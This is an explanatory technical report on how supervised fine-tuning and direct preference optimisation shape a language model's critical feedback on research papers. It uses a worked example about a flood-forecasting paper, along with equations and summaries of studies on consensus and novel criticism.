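# Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for generating critical feedback: agreement with reviewers and novel criticism

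## What does it mean for critical feedback to match a consensus or to be novel?

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are two ways of training a language model to write critical feedback, which is text that points out faults in a piece of work, or asks for changes, so that its author can improve it. In their 2007 review of research on feedback in teaching, Hattie and Timperley describe feedback more broadly, as information that an agent (a teacher, a book, oneself) provides about a person's performance or understanding, which includes encouragement. Research on critical feedback leaves out praise and keeps complaints, questions and suggestions.

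AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, has already run an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Developers also want models that can critique the output of other AI systems. *Critique-RL* (2025) presents trained critics as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. In the experiments in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), strong models gave better answers after reading critiques from weaker ones, but low-quality critiques reduced the gain.

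Research on critical feedback usually draws on the peer review of scientific papers, because several people criticise the same work and its authors reply in writing. Much of the data comes from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (Arous, Kennard and colleagues, 2026) describes ICLR as the only major AI venue that releases its reviews for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Three to five reviewers typically read each submission. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two thirds of the papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 had exactly four reviews, and that authors replied to 80 per cent of reviews in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. Several papers now use those replies as a training signal, including *RbtAct* (2026) and *ActReview* (2026).

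A review is usually a list of separate points, and research mostly considers these points individually. This report calls each one a feedback item, meaning one self-contained criticism, question or suggestion. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, by Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, scores each point in the weakness section of a review. *RbtAct* justifies this approach by noting that authors react to parts of a review, so one label for the whole review would not separate what they accepted from what they refused.

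### The two training methods and the claim about them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, one word or word fragment at a time. For critical feedback, the examples are usually comments that human reviewers wrote.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons or quality scores to make better outputs more likely than worse ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the variant most relevant here, uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those under a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalises the new model for diverging far from it.

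According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SFT gives a model a specific response to learn, while preference training gives it information about what a better response looks like and what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, explains why imitation alone can fall short. A model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

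Mun, Jung and colleagues (*GOODPOINT*, 2026) applied SFT and then DPO to a small open model that comments on papers, and reported that "DPO drives novelty, while SFT drives alignment". They suggest this is because SFT directly imitates successful human feedback, whereas DPO optimises preferences over broader dimensions of quality.

If this holds beyond the experiment, it matters for how to build a critic. A tool for a student who has no reviewers should find what reviewers would have found, and on this account SFT helps a lot with that. A tool that works alongside four human reviewers adds little by repeating them. The same is true of a tool for overseeing AI output, where the fault that matters may be one that people seldom mention. But the contrast comes from a secondary analysis (it isn't in the *GoodPoint* abstract on the ICML conference website), and both of its key terms have narrow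 meanings.

### Success and consensus

The GoodPoint method classifies human feedback by the authors' replies. An item is *valid* if the authors agree with it and do not rebut it. It is *actionable* if they commit to revising the paper or defer the matter to future work. It is not actionable if they only point to a passage that already covers the matter, or if they agree but change nothing. An item that is both valid and actionable is *successful*.

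Promising future work takes little effort, and authors under review have strong reasons to be agreeable. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers at ICLR 2025 raised 23 per cent of their scores after the authors replied. The conference accepted 56 per cent of the papers whose scores rose and 8 per cent of those whose scores did not change. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that such incentives shape the replies. So "successful" means only that the authors accepted the criticism. They may have accepted a mistaken one or rejected a correct one.

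No author had seen the model's feedback on the test papers, so there were no replies to it. Mun and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict the reply to each item, and used an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) to screen out poor-quality items. A model's "successful" feedback here means feedback that this procedure predicts would succeed.

*Consensus feedback* is successful feedback that more than one human reviewer of the same paper raised. Identifying it requires a rule for when two items count as the same. Mun and colleagues require at least one concrete point on which the items agree about the part of the paper, the deficiency, the dimension of quality at stake and the action requested. A shared topic is not enough. In an example from Kim and colleagues, who use a similar rule, two reviewers both object to Figure 2 but make different criticisms,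 one that it has no error bars and the other that its colours are hard to read.

People find these judgements difficult. When three experienced annotators in the GoodPoint study decided whether pairs of items matched, their agreement was about 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Mun and colleagues treat consensus as a proxy for importance, reasoning that a problem several readers notice independently is probably real. Kim and colleagues provide some support for this. They had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A single AI reviewer reproduced 27 per cent of all the human criticisms, but 36 per cent of those the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Good criticisms seem to attract more agreement, though the two estimates have overlapping margins of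 error. Reviewers also agree on some criticisms because those criticisms fit almost any paper.

Model feedback that is predicted to succeed is *aligned* if it matches a consensus item and *novel* if it matches none. The rate for each group is the number of items in it divided by the number of all items the model wrote, including those not predicted to succeed, which belong to neither group.

### One paper and five concerns

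Suppose a paper proposes a neural network that forecasts river floods. Five reviewers each write two items of feedback, one asking for more datasets and one making another point. Later sections return to this example.

| Concern | What the reviewers ask or object to | Reviewers who raise it | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test the method on more datasets | 5 | 50% |
| B | Compare it with a stronger recent forecasting model | 2 | 20% |
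| C | Define the symbols in the method section | 1 | 10% |
| D | The random split puts days of the same flood into both training and test data, so the reported accuracy is too high | 1 | 10% |
| E | Report how long the network takes to run | 1 | 10% |

Concern A is common and generic, and a reviewer could write it after reading just the abstract. To raise concern D, which is rare and specific, a reviewer must have read how the paper divides its data and know that a flood lasts several days. Concern D is also the only item in the table that could overturn the paper's main result.

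Suppose the authors accept all five concerns and promise to revise. The consensus set is then A and B. A model that raises C, D or E produces novel feedback if the predictor forecasts that the authors will accept it. Feedback can be novel in this sense without being original, so the request to define some symbols counts as much as the discovery about the data.

The size of the panel also affects whether a criticism matches the consensus. Suppose 40 per cent of a large pool of reviewers would raise B if asked. In a panel of three drawn at random, two or more reviewers would raise B only about 35 per cent of the time. On most such panels, this fairly ordinary request for a better comparison would fall outside the consensus and would count as novel if a model made it.

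To measure how well a model matches the consensus, Mun and colleagues use three standard quantities. *Precision* is the share of the model's items that match something in the consensus set. *Recall* is the share of the consensus set that the model's items match. *F1* combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model must do well on both to get a high F1.

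Suppose a model writes four items on the flood paper, A, B, D and F. No reviewer made point F, which is that river gauges often break at high water, so the records omit the worst floods. Two of the four items match the consensus, so the model's precision is 0.5. It found both consensus items, so its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. A second model writes only A. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.67, although most authors would rather have the four items.

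Precision falls by the same amount whenever a model raises an item outside the consensus, whether that item is D or a complaint about an experiment that the paper never ran. The novel rate separates these two cases, as far as the predictor of author replies can be trusted, but it can also rise because a model writes more clearly about familiar subjects, even if it looks for nothing new. Suppose an untrained model writes "consider checking the data split", which the predictor rejects as too vague to act on, and a trained model spells out concern D in full. The novel rate goes up, although both models noticed the same thing.

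### Other things that "novel" could mean

Feedback is *uncovered* if it matches nothing that any human reviewer of the paper wrote, which is probably what readers will take "novel" to mean. On the flood paper, only F is uncovered, while D is novel by GoodPoint's definition even though a reviewer wrote it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' items were uncovered. This figure cannot be compared with a novel rate from GoodPoint, because GoodPoint's definition includes points that only one reviewer made and also requires predicted success.

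*Diversity* is how much a model's outputs differ from one another, regardless of what the human reviewers wrote. If a model produced F on every run on the flood paper, all its feedback would be uncovered but it would have no diversity. A model that produced A to E in the same proportions as the reviewers would be fairly diverse without giving any uncovered feedback. Real systems can produce new criticism and still have low diversity. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper. The two items made the same criticism in 21 per cent of pairs from AI reviewers and about 3 per cent of pairs from humans. The AI reviewers used three models from different companies, so repeated runs of a single model would presumably overlap even more.

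Reviewers also often comment on the novelty of the paper itself, for instance by objecting that someone has already published the idea. Such a comment can be aligned or novel, depending on whether it matches the consensus. Mun and colleagues sorted the models' feedback into eleven subjects, including the paper's novelty, and compared each trained model with the model they had started from. After DPO, the rate of successful comments on the paper's novelty fell to zero.

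## Why does supervised fine-tuning favour what reviewers commonly say?

Supervised fine-tuning makes the human comments in its training data more probable by minimising a loss, the negative log-likelihood of the human text. If x is the paper and the comment consists of the tokens (words or word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on, then

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token in the comment. Each term depends on the probability that the model gave to the next human token, given the paper and the human's words up to that point. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token at 10 per cent adds 2.3, and a token at 1 per cent adds 4.6. Training minimises the average over the whole dataset. No part of the formula refers to whether the comment is correct or would help the author.

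### Many reviewers, one mixture

Several people comment on the same paper, and the model cannot give all their comments a probability of 1. It has to divide the probability among them. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model only has to choose which of the five concerns about the flood paper to raise, with probabilities q_A to q_E. Given the shares in the reviews, the average loss is

−(0.5 log q_A + 0.2 log q_B + 0.1 log q_C + 0.1 log q_D + 0.1 log q_E)

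The loss is lowest, at 1.36, when the model gives each concern a probability equal to its share of the reviews, which is 50 per cent for A, 20 for B and 10 for each of the others. A model that ignores A's popularity and gives all five concerns 20 per cent has a loss of 1.61, and so does one that exaggerates it by giving A 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states that when several experts supply the training examples, the model with the lowest loss is the plain average of the experts, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

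Another common way to state this result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The forward KL divergence averages, over the comments people wrote, how much less probable each comment is under the model than among people. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that this divergence differs from the loss only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other.

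The direction of the divergence matters because the average is over human comments. If people sometimes raise D and the model never does, the divergence is infinite. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) describes this heavy penalty for dropping anything in the demonstrations. On the flood paper, cutting D from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the loss by about 0.37, even if the other four concerns share the freed probability. Giving 1 per cent of the probability to a complaint that nobody made raises the loss by only 0.01.

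The loss therefore keeps rare criticisms rare but doesn't remove them. If a model with the ideal probabilities wrote four items independently, it would raise A at least once 94 per cent of the time and D 34 per cent of the time. On average, 70 per cent of its items would be A or B, the two consensus concerns. Real lists avoid repetition, which makes D more likely to appear.

### Sampling makes common concerns more common

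Most systems adjust a model's probabilities with a *temperature* before sampling from them. They raise each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour whatever was already likely. Mun and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for every model in the GoodPoint study.

Applying a temperature of 0.7 directly to the five concerns raises A from 50 to about 64 per cent and lowers each rare concern from 10 to about 6 per cent. A becomes ten times as likely as D, up from five times. The consensus concerns together rise from 70 to 81 per cent.

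The calculation above is an approximation, because real sampling chooses one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying a temperature to each token is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens without information about the texts they lead to. The result therefore depends on where the comments diverge, and the calculation would be exact if each concern had its own first word.

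Suppose instead that comments on A, B, D and E begin with "The evaluation", while comments on C begin with "The notation". The model first samples "evaluation" or "notation" and then samples the concern, and the temperature applies at both steps.

| Concern | Share in the reviews | Temperature 0.7, one choice | Temperature 0.7, two choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more datasets | 50% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
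| B: stronger comparison | 20% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| C: undefined symbols | 10% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| D: leaking data split | 10% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| E: running time | 10% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

Criticisms C and D were equally common in the reviews, but C loses more probability because its opening is unusual. A rare criticism keeps more of its probability if it starts like a common one.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. With *top-p* sampling, the system keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Mun and colleagues set p to 0.8 for Qwen3-8B, the small open model they started from. If this rule applied to whole concerns after the temperature adjustment, A and B together would reach 81 per cent, so C, D and E would be discarded. The effect is less drastic when the rule applies to individual tokens, but it still favours common concerns.

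### When averaging reviewers helps

Favouring common outputs can make an imitator better than the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of its experts. In their setting, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 can't achieve this, because its output is the average of the experts' and so its expected reward is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model chooses the output with the most total support, which amounts to a majority vote. If the experts make different mistakes, the votes for wrong answers are split and the right answer gets the most support.

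Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on chess games between players rated below a cap. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third model, with a cap of 1500, did not play better than the players in its training data. They think this model did not improve on its players because stronger players' moves are less varied, and their measurements of moves in common positions fit that explanation.

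The mistakes also have to be independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of a set of invented facts and made random errors about the rest. A model that imitated them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a vote does not correct.

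This carries over to reviewing only partly. Suppose E is a mistake, because the flood paper does report the running time and one reviewer missed the table. Sampling at 0.7 reduces how often the model repeats that mistake from 10 to about 6 per cent, but it does the same to D, the most important criticism of the paper. A chess position usually has only a few good moves, so a move that hardly anyone plays is probably bad, but a paper can have many separate faults, and a comment that only one reviewer makes may be a misreading or may be something the others overlooked. Voting doesn't distinguish between the two. And if A is a lazy request that the paper doesn't need to meet, the model will keep making it, because every reviewer does.

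Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to surpass the experts, and it suits reviewing better. If people write more about subjects they know well, a model can learn the right answer for each subject from those who know it. Reviewers who understand rivers are presumably more likely to review papers about floods, so D should be more common in reviews of flood papers than in reviews generally. A model that takes in the paper's subject could learn this, but it would still be learning how often reviewers of such papers make a given criticism.

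### What the loss leaves out

The training data for SFT contain no bad examples. Vague or false versions of D are absent from the data, as are good criticisms that no reviewer made, so the loss cannot distinguish between them.

Supervised fine-tuning also weights concerns by how common and how long they are, regardless of their importance. Concerns C and D are equally common, so they have equal weight in the loss if they are equally long. Because the loss is summed over tokens, a long complaint about notation counts for more than a short remark that undermines the main result.

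Most of the tokens in a comment are also generic phrasing. In a forty-word version of D, perhaps ten words identify the fault, and the rest could appear in thousands of reviews. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by learning to sound like a reviewer. The comment also doesn't record how the reviewer noticed that the split was faulty.

An experiment in mathematics suggests that leaving out the reasoning matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 solved problems. Training on the full reasoning raised its score on a competition test from 14.7 to 66.0 per cent, while training on only the final written solutions raised it to 17.0 per cent. Weaker models given the full reasoning tended to copy its length and gained little. Published reviews look more like the final solutions, so a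 small model trained on them may well learn to sound like a reviewer before it learns to judge papers. This is an inference from mathematics, however, and training on reviews could have different effects.

### Rare criticisms need more data

The argument about mixtures assumed unlimited data. In practice each paper has a handful of reviews, so the model must generalise from other papers. A request for more datasets fits almost any paper, but D in its exact form fits few, so the model has to connect it with other cases in which related data ended up on both sides of a split. If it doesn't, its probability of raising D could be far below 10 per cent.

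Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, analyse a related handicap. Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training on general text, leaves some concepts with much more support than others. They define the *prior barrier* as the logarithm of the ratio between the pretrained model's support for the best-supported competing concept and its support for the concept it should learn. If the model favours a generic comment 20 times as strongly as D, the barrier is about 3. If it favours the comment 400 times as strongly, the barrier is about 6. In their bound, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the barrier. A rare criticism then needs more examples, but reviewers supply fewer.

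Research on whether SFT generalises at all has moved in its favour. In 2025 Chu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. According to the summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they used a card game and a navigation task, and found that SFT did well on familiar versions but poorly on changed ones, while RL handled both. The finding became known as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

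Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that such comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. SFT did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all. It did roughly as well with about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, and better with a suitable mixture of sources.

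Their explanation is directly relevant to rare criticisms. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully on new tasks. In their simplified mathematical model, SFT generalises only to methods that are common enough in the data.

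*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also found that plain SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning with appropriate data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that poor results may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent inability. None of this work trained models to review papers, and mathematical answers are much easier to check than criticisms. Still, it suggests that a preference for common criticisms is not a fixed property of SFT. More examples of rare criticisms might teach a model to make them without preference training.

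### OpenReviewer: imitation without a filter

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, tried plain imitation on a large scale. They collected 141,000 reviews from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and kept about 79,000, filtering mainly for high self-reported reviewer confidence. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write the whole review, including the rating. They did not use the paper authors' replies to the reviews.

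OpenReviewer's developers wanted to correct the overly generous reviews produced by general-purpose models. On 400 test papers, OpenReviewer and human reviewers both gave an average rating of 5.4 out of 10. GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI, averaged 7.7, and the Llama model without review training averaged 8.1. OpenReviewer's rating exactly matched that of at least one human reviewer on 55.5 per cent of the papers, compared with 23.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 14.0 per cent for the Llama model.

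This is a clear improvement in severity, and it is what frequency matching would produce. It is weaker evidence that OpenReviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Its ratings differed from each paper's average human rating by a mean of 0.96 points. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, giving every paper a 5.4 would have produced a mean error of about 0.96 or less.

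To evaluate the text of the reviews, Idahl and Ahmadi asked GPT-4o to judge which of two reviews aligned better with the human experts' reviews. OpenReviewer won 60 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o and 76 per cent of those with a larger Llama model. They acknowledge that this approach assumes that similarity to human reviews equals quality. A review would therefore get no credit for finding a serious fault that every human reviewer had missed.

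### What a filter for successful feedback changes

Mun and colleagues fine-tuned their SFT model only on successful feedback, from about 6,000 papers. This filter removes some comments that authors rebutted, including misreadings. If E is a mistake and the flood paper's authors say so, the filter removes E from the training data and D's share rises from 10 to 11 per cent. Unlike a majority vote, the filter can separate a rare mistake from a rare discovery, as long as the authors' replies are reliable.

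A concern's share after filtering is proportional to its share before filtering times the rate at which authors accept it and promise to act. Filtering does not directly depend on how rare or important the concern is. Suppose authors dispute half of the criticisms like D, because so much depends on them, and accept everything else. D then falls to about 5 per cent and A rises to 53 per cent. If authors instead refuse half of all requests for more datasets and accept everything else, A falls to 33 per cent and D rises to 13 per cent.

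The filter probably changes the mix of comments only modestly. In a test sample of 1,000 human comments from the study, authors had accepted 864 as valid. If that is typical, removing the invalid ones could increase any type of comment's share by at most about a sixth. The requirement that authors promise to act removes more comments, but the types that were common before filtering are still common among those that remain.

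The form of the training examples also matters. Mun and colleagues made each SFT target from one reviewer's successful comments. The flood paper's five reviewers therefore give five possible targets, all of which contain A but only one of which contains D. A target that merged all five reviews and removed the duplicates would contain each concern once, and a model that imitated it perfectly would raise D as often as A.

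## What does DPO change, and when does it favour uncommon criticisms?

Direct preference optimisation makes a criticism more or less frequent depending on whether it is preferred to other feedback. DPO usually starts from a model that has already learned reviewers' habits through SFT, so those habits still affect the result. But the preferences can override them, making criticisms that reviewers rarely raise more frequent or those they often raise less frequent. A short derivation gives the size of the effect.

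### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with a goal that earlier methods pursued through reinforcement learning. Suppose a number r(x, y), the reward, measures how good feedback y is for paper x, and the model gives y the probability π(y | x). The model should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model, π_ref. It should therefore maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

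where β sets the price of moving away. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one behind SFT, because it averages over the model's own outputs and not over human comments. Dropping a criticism therefore costs the model little, while writing text that the reference model almost never writes costs a lot.

The divergence is itself an average, of log(π / π_ref), so the two terms combine into one:

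−β × average of log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The square brackets hold the reference probability, scaled up for good feedback. Dividing by the total over all possible feedback, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The whole objective then equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself:

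π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

They then use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that feedback y⁺ beats feedback y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Both texts concern the same paper, so log Z(x) cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that a computer can calculate, and DPO minimises

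loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

averaged over all pairs of a chosen text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻. The reward has disappeared from the formula, but the model that minimises the loss is the one that would have maximised the reward, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and there are enough comparisons.

### What the pairs reward

The formula for π* shows how DPO would change the probabilities of the five concerns about the flood paper, given a starting model that has learned the reviewers' frequencies exactly and a β of 0.1. If the pairs give one concern a reward 0.2 higher than the rest, the formula multiplies its probability by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, before rescaling.

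| Concern | Starting model | Pairs give D the edge | Pairs give A the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more datasets | 50% | 30.5% | 88.1% |
| B: stronger comparison | 20% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| C: undefined symbols | 10% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| D: leaking data split | 10% | 45.1% | 2.4% |
| E: running time | 10% | 6.1% | 2.4% |

When the preference pairs reward D, the rare and specific concern, it becomes the most common one, and the two consensus concerns fall from 70 to 43 per cent of the items. The consensus concerns rise to 93 per cent when the pairs reward A instead. The DPO loss has no term for rarity, so DPO favours uncommon criticisms when they are preferred in the pairs, and otherwise it can suppress them far more strongly than SFT does.

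Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that D wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons. DPO amplifies this small advantage because its formula raises the odds of winning to the power 1/β, which here is the tenth power. If D won 60 per cent of its comparisons, it would make up 87 per cent of the items. With β at 0.5, the original reward gap of 0.2 would raise D's share only from 10 to 14 per cent.

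The penalty stops the model from raising only D. In the example, the objective is 0.020 if the model stays as it was and 0.049 at the optimum. It is −0.030 if the model always raises D, because the penalty for dropping the other four concerns then exceeds the extra reward.

The formula also multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a criticism that no human made can become common after DPO only if the reference model already produces it occasionally. If the reference model gives concern F, the broken river gauges that no reviewer mentioned, a probability of 0.1 per cent, an edge of 0.2 raises it to 0.7 per cent, and F would need an edge of about 0.47 to reach 10 per cent.

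These figures describe the end point of ideal training, but many datasets have no such end point. For example, a corruption pair consists of real feedback and a copy deliberately worsened in one respect, and the original is always preferred. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data best with an infinite reward gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, the learning rate and length of training then determine how far the model moves.

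### How one training step works

Each gradient step in DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, scaling both changes by β and by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is large when the model still ranks the pair wrongly, relative to the reference model, and small once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the model and its reference are identical at the start of training. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 once the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened by 20. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make a model degenerate.

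*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a positive part, which raises the probability of the chosen text, and a negative part, which lowers that of the rejected text. The SFT loss has only the positive part.

The negative part also makes the model learn less from the generic phrasing that dominates SFT. If the two versions of D in a pair start with the same ten words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss, so the model learns only from the words that follow. When the wording differs throughout, the cancellation isn't exact, but a shared style still affects training much less than it does in SFT.

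### Learning a direction from human-written winners

DPO may not produce feedback like that of human reviewers, even when they wrote all the chosen texts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between the two texts in a pair and improve beyond the better one.

The simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings per answer. The researchers trained a small Llama model, which initially averaged 5.9 headings, on answers with two or three.

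| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, yet the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to add more headings, and the pairs set no upper limit. SFT can also overshoot its examples. When Geng and colleagues trained the same model on answers with nine headings, it averaged 24.6. But SFT on answers with fewer headings than the model already used reduced its number of headings, while DPO on the same answers did not.

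The effect also appeared for general quality, on a much smaller scale. Geng and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and kept only answers from models weaker than the one they were training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger test, they trained a different 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 that its developers had reached with pairs from much stronger models.

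They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The classifier has a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose a student misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and its two teachers misclassify 40 and 47 per cent. Copying either teacher would make the student worse. But the better teacher's direction is closer to the true one, so the difference between the teachers' directions points partly towards the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, which is unlikely to line up with the student's own errors when there are many dimensions. Training on the difference therefore improves the student, provided it stops before the teachers' errors accumulate.

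For reviewing, then, the human comments need not be as good as the feedback the developer wants. If each pair contains a reviewer's version of D and a vaguer one, the model can learn to be more specific, and its criticism may go beyond the reviewer's by naming the floods that appear in both training and test data. The danger, as with the headings, is that if the chosen comments also tend to contain slightly more requests for experiments, the model may come to generate far too many.

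*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once the contrast is sufficient. Geng and colleagues likewise found no further gain once the average gap exceeded about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The headings experiment, however, shows that a model can surpass its chosen examples on at least one simple feature. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen answers reduced the benefit, but that making them better than the model's own answers added little. Neither paper tested whether a model can surpass its examples in noticing faults, as opposed to describing them precisely.

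### Novelty as a by-product of specificity

Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting existing data as an easy way to make pairs, and Mun and colleagues built part of their GoodPoint preference data this way. This matters for novelty because if both sides of a pair raise D, one in full and one vaguely, the pair contains no information about whether D is a better criticism than A.

The pairs can still change how often the model raises each concern. Suppose that when the starting model raises A, it does so in a specific form 10 per cent of the time, because a request for more datasets is easy to make in general terms. The figure is 80 per cent for D, which is hard to state without details, and 50 per cent for each of the other three concerns. Suppose also that the pairs give every specific comment a reward 0.2 higher than every vague one, with β at 0.1 as before. The formula for π* then lowers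 A from 50 to 26 per cent and raises D from 10 to 20 per cent, even though no pair compared A with D or rewarded novelty. The two consensus concerns together fall from 70 to 53 per cent.

This depends on the model learning from the pairs to prefer specific criticisms on any subject, and on rare criticisms being the specific ones. On the flood paper, a request to define some symbols is as rare as D and much less demanding. Pairs that reward a supportive tone would not obviously favour D, and might work against it, since it is hard to tell authors gently that their main result is wrong.

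### Where the probability goes

Lowering the probability of one text raises the total probability of the others. Which texts gain most depends on whether the rejected text was already likely. A simplified model with an adjustable score for each of the five concerns shows why. A step that only pushes one concern down lowers its score and raises each other concern's score in proportion to that other concern's own current probability, so the most common of the others gains the most. The table shows the result of one such step of size 1, starting from the reviewers' frequencies.

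| Concern | Before | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: more datasets | 50% | 34.5% | 62.0% |
| B: stronger comparison | 20% | 27.8% | 18.4% |
| C: undefined symbols | 10% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| D: leaking data split | 10% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| E: running time | 10% | 12.6% | 8.3% |

If the rejected text is what the model would usually write, every other concern gains probability, including the rare ones. If the rejected text is already rare, nearly every concern loses probability and A gains what they lose. In the last column, B, C and E lose probability even though no pair rejected them.

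Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved it for a simple classifier and looked for it in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. During DPO, every kind they tracked became less likely. Only the text made by picking the most probable token at each point became more likely, with its average log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. That text is not necessarily good, and making it more likely reinforces whatever habits the model had at the start. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

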